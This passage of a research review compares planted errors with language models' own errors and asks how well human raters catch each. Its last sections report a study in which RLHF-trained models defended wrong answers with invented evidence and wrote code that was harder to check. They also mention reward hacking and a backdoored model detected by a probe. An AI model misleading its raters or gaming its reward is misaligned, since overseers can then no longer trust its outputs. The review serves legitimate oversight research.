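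Reviewers missed many of the planted bugs even with plenty of time. They came from the same pool of contractors who rate answers for ChatGPT's training, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Ordinary ChatGPT and the trained critic, CriticGPT, both caught substantially more planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show this result in a chart but don't give percentages in the text. They attribute it mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

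#### Errors in "flawless" answers

Another experiment found natural errors that raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the criticism in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

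These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out. We can't conclude that a quarter of all "flawless" answers were bad, or that the criticisms made people four times as good at finding errors. Some contractors may have accepted a false criticism, since the critics sometimes invent problems. But the critic did find hundreds of errors that a paid rater had missed, and a collection of bugs that raters had caught would contain none of them.

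Natural errors can also be very hard to find in difficult tasks. In another experiment, the researchers sampled ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had both working and failing ones. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the critics didn't help significantly.

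#### Training on planted bugs

The critic's performance also shows that the two kinds of bug differ. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs but only 63% of the time on natural ones, partly because people did better on the natural bugs. But a version of the critic trained mostly on planted bugs also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Raters who practised on planted errors might pick up the same habit, doing well on tests with similar errors but overlooking others.

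### What experts mark in long answers

Code differs from prose because reviewers can run it. For prose, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built HaluQuestQA, which pairs 698 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five with the most upvoted answer to each and an answer by the March 2023 version of GPT-4. People who had studied the relevant subject at university marked about 1,800 faulty passages and explained what was wrong with each. The table gives the length of the passages they marked for four kinds of fault.

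| Kind of fault | Phrase | One sentence | Several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 42.4% | 44.9% | 12.7% |
| Irrelevant content | 25.0% | 39.1% | 35.9% |
| Missing content | 35.8% | 34.6% | 29.6% |
| Unhelpful example or link | 31.2% | 30.8% | 38.0% |

Most planted factual errors are a phrase long, such as a changed date, name or number, but more than half of the factual errors that experts marked were longer. In a Reddit user's explanation of why nuclear weapons are difficult to build, one expert objected to the statement that uranium is "a fairly rare element". The same passage correctly adds that a bomb needs a much rarer form of uranium, so a reader who remembers only that bomb material is scarce would probably accept the statement. An editor replacing single details would be unlikely to produce an error like this.

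Sachdeva and colleagues scored the factual accuracy of human and GPT-4 answers by the share of sentences without a factual error, and scored other qualities in a similar way. Both sets of answers did well on accuracy and relevance but badly on completeness and on the usefulness of their references. GPT-4 gave some web links that were wrong or made up. Researchers usually plant false facts, so their results cover only some of the faults in ordinary answers. Lay raters probably notice missing content less often than false claims. If so, error-injection studies overstate the share of all faults that raters would catch. Invented links have the opposite effect, since a rater can expose one by clicking on it.

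HaluQuestQA has the same selection problem as OpenAI's natural bugs, because it includes only errors that an expert noticed. For about 15% of the questions, more than one expert judged which answer was better, and the researchers measured their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. These figures are for overall preferences, but experts who disagree so much about which answer is better probably notice different errors too, so the 1,800 passages are likely to be an undercount.

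### How bad and how obvious

Absurd planted errors, such as Wu and Aji's ten cups of coffee a day, inflate detection rates. When researchers forbid absurd changes, or require errors that a critic sometimes misses, the planted errors may be harder to spot than typical natural ones.

A mistake can be severe without being obvious, like the fivefold overdose in Warren and colleagues' study. Severity mainly affects how many points a rater takes off after noticing a mistake. If planted errors are more severe than natural ones, as in OpenAI's code, a study will overstate how many points raters take off for the errors they notice, even if it correctly measures how often they notice them.

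### How many errors, and in how long an answer

Many studies plant one error in an otherwise correct answer. Models' own errors are often more numerous, and they become more common as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and looked each one up in Wikipedia, then on Google if Wikipedia didn't support it. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500.

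These averages understate how unreliable the added text is. If a 500-word biography repeated the 100-word one and then added more facts at the same density, about 10.5% of the added facts would have to be unsupported to bring the average down to 90.5%, nearly double the 5.5% in the first 100 words. Zhao and colleagues think the model gives its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later. As evidence, they found that accuracy dropped more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Accuracy fell less in descriptions of things such as viruses, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

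In one of their experiments, the biographies averaged about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 9.2% of those facts lacked support, or five or six errors per biography. This count is rough because the checker's verdicts matched those of human judges on only 89% of facts, so some of the "errors" will be the checker's own mistakes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors. Those that remained might concern facts that raters are less likely to know.

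#### What several errors do to a rating

As with the journal reviewers, a rater has more chances to find something wrong when an answer contains several errors. A rater with an independent 25% chance of noticing each error will notice at least one of six 82% of the time. Studies that plant one error therefore understate the chance that a rater finds something wrong with a typical long answer, though the rater will still miss most of the errors.

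That doesn't mean raters would choose the more accurate answer more often. In a planted pair, one answer is clean, but in ordinary rating both answers may contain errors. Suppose a rater prefers the answer in which they noticed fewer errors and picks at random if the numbers are equal. If one answer has one error and the other has none, they will choose the clean answer 62.5% of the time. If one has five errors and the other has six, they will choose the more accurate answer only about 56% of the time, because they now notice errors in both answers and the number they notice in each depends partly on chance. So a comparison with a clean answer overstates how well preferences track small differences in accuracy.

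The number of errors also changes how length affects a rater's chance of checking a false claim. Suppose that 100 words contain 12 claims and 500 words contain 60. A rater who can check only three has a 25% chance of reaching a single planted error in the short answer and a 5% chance in the long one. With natural errors at the rates Zhao and colleagues found, the chance of checking at least one false claim instead rises with length, from about 16% to 26%. A study that puts the same single error into answers of different lengths would therefore exaggerate how much length hides inaccuracy. It would also not reflect the fact that longer answers usually contain more errors, so raters who prefer them often choose the answer with more mistakes.

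### Where in the answer

Natural errors seem to be more common later in an answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested sixteen models on 600 prompts that each asked for five facts about one topic. The models answered the first request correctly 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1% of the time, with a drop of about five percentage points at each step. These were small models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and were much less accurate than GPT-4o. Some of the decline could also come from the order of the questions, because another model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have tended to ask about the basic facts first.

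If raters read the end of an answer less carefully, late errors would be harder to catch. But planted and natural errors would have to differ a lot more in position for that alone to matter much. Suppose a rater catches 40% of errors in the first of five parts of an answer, and five points fewer in each later part, down to 20% in the last. That rater would catch 30% of planted errors spread evenly over the five parts, and about 29% of natural errors distributed as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found.

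The content of late errors may matter more. If Zhao and colleagues are right about why accuracy declines, late errors will tend to involve minor details that the model was unsure of, such as the year someone changed jobs. The errors that Nahar and colleagues and Warren and colleagues planted changed the main answer to the question. Raters have more reason to think about the main answer and are more likely to already have some idea of it, so these studies probably overstate how often raters would catch errors in side details.

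Models' own errors may also cluster. In the five-fact prompts, a model that had just got three facts wrong in a row answered the next one correctly 24% of the time, compared with 45% when the previous fact was right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe errors as cascading, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of their topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed, so a model that got three facts wrong in a row was probably writing about a topic on which it makes many errors anyway.

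Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether an early mistake causes later ones. They changed a fact in the first sentence of a biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In the second sentence, 91.5% of the facts were supported, compared with 92.0% without the change, and later sentences were no worse. At least in GPT-4o's biographies, one early mistake doesn't lead to many more. Within a single answer, planting several independent errors therefore imitates natural ones reasonably well, but some answers in the set should have many more errors than others.

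### How plausible

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, tested whether deliberate errors look like real ones. They had models write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' exercises and compared them with students' attempts. Two of the researchers rated 401 programs from 1 to 5 for how well the error matched a beginner's misconception, without knowing which ones students had written. The simulated errors, all by Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 4.27 and the students' errors 3.78, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations.

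The simulated errors were probably more convincing because they were simpler. The prompts asked for exactly one logical error per program, and 68% of the simulated errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early, compared with 37% of the students' errors. Another 28% of the students' errors, compared with 7% of the simulated ones, didn't fit any named category. These included programs with several faults and programs whose whole approach was wrong.

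Keramati and colleagues also report that the raters took 83.7% of the simulated programs for human work, and conclude that these and the real students' programs were functionally indistinguishable. But they don't report the same figure for the real students' programs, so the raters may have answered "human" most of the time for both.

The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because its natural errors were made by students and its raters judged how typical an error was, not whether they would have missed it. An error that looks like a textbook misconception might be easier to catch, since teachers know to look for it. The study shows more clearly that a model asked to make one mistake produces a self-contained one. Raters in a localisation test can point to the sentence containing such an error, but they would find it much harder to point to a faulty argument that runs through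 three paragraphs. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well raters localise natural ones.

#### Evaluators and an invented charter

*Plausibility as Failure* gives examples of natural errors that experienced readers accepted. Three academic researchers judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The last round used six prompts about subjects such as laws, charters and events, several of which did not exist. The false premises were planted, but the chatbots made their own mistakes in responding to them.

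One prompt asked what changes a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education had made. Mistral's Le Chat described the charter's contents and wrote that UNESCO had adopted it in May 2025. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this problem. In another case, Gemini described the results of a fictitious summit in Brussels and cited credible documents that discussed the same general topics but not the summit.

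Errors like these are hard to produce by editing a correct answer, because there is no correct detail to replace. An answer that contains one is fluent and consistent, and its sources are real. Edited answers often contradict themselves, as the Independence Day example did, so studies that use them may overstate how often raters would notice an invention that fits the rest of the text.

The evaluators also judged similar cases inconsistently. When DeepSeek planned a train journey to a meeting, one of them gave its answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no actual timetable. Another noted the same omission and gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment. The study is small and reports selected cases without a detection rate. The evaluators were members of the research team and knew the study's purpose, which should have made them more alert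 than ordinary users.

### Errors that survive human approval

Raters also influence which natural errors remain, because RLHF discourages only the mistakes that lower their ratings. Suppose a model's answers contain 50 errors that raters catch 60% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time, so that raters catch 35% overall. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often raters catch it, 20 of the first kind and 45 of the second will remain. Raters will then catch only about 25% of the 65 remaining errors, even though the raters are no worse than before and the model hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

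Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing without making answers more accurate. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The first model's rewards came from one of two reward models, fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to votes from Chatbot Arena. The second was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

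The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before RLHF | Wrong verdicts, after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
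| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | not given | 18.3 points higher |

The approval rate rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, but correctness barely changed. The model trained to answer questions defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. The model trained to write programs produced code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people usually check for.

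The conditions favoured the model's arguments. Evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they had to skim and rely heavily on what the model told them. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of the questions, when random guessing would be wrong on 50%. Raters who had read the passage might have resisted the trained model's arguments much better.

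Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the programs from RLHF. OpenAI's critic, built to detect deliberate errors, likewise did worse on errors that nobody had planted.

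A later review of the code casts doubt on the evidence that RLHF caused the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't rule out the effect in the other experiments, but the large increases in the table may reflect faulty training more than what would happen at a company with a working system.

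Chandna and colleagues don't question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The simpler process, in which training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the rest, also doesn't depend on Wen and colleagues' results. If it occurs, studies with planted errors would overestimate how well raters catch errors in a trained model's answers, because planted errors can include kinds that the model has learned to avoid. None of these studies measures the size of that overestimate.
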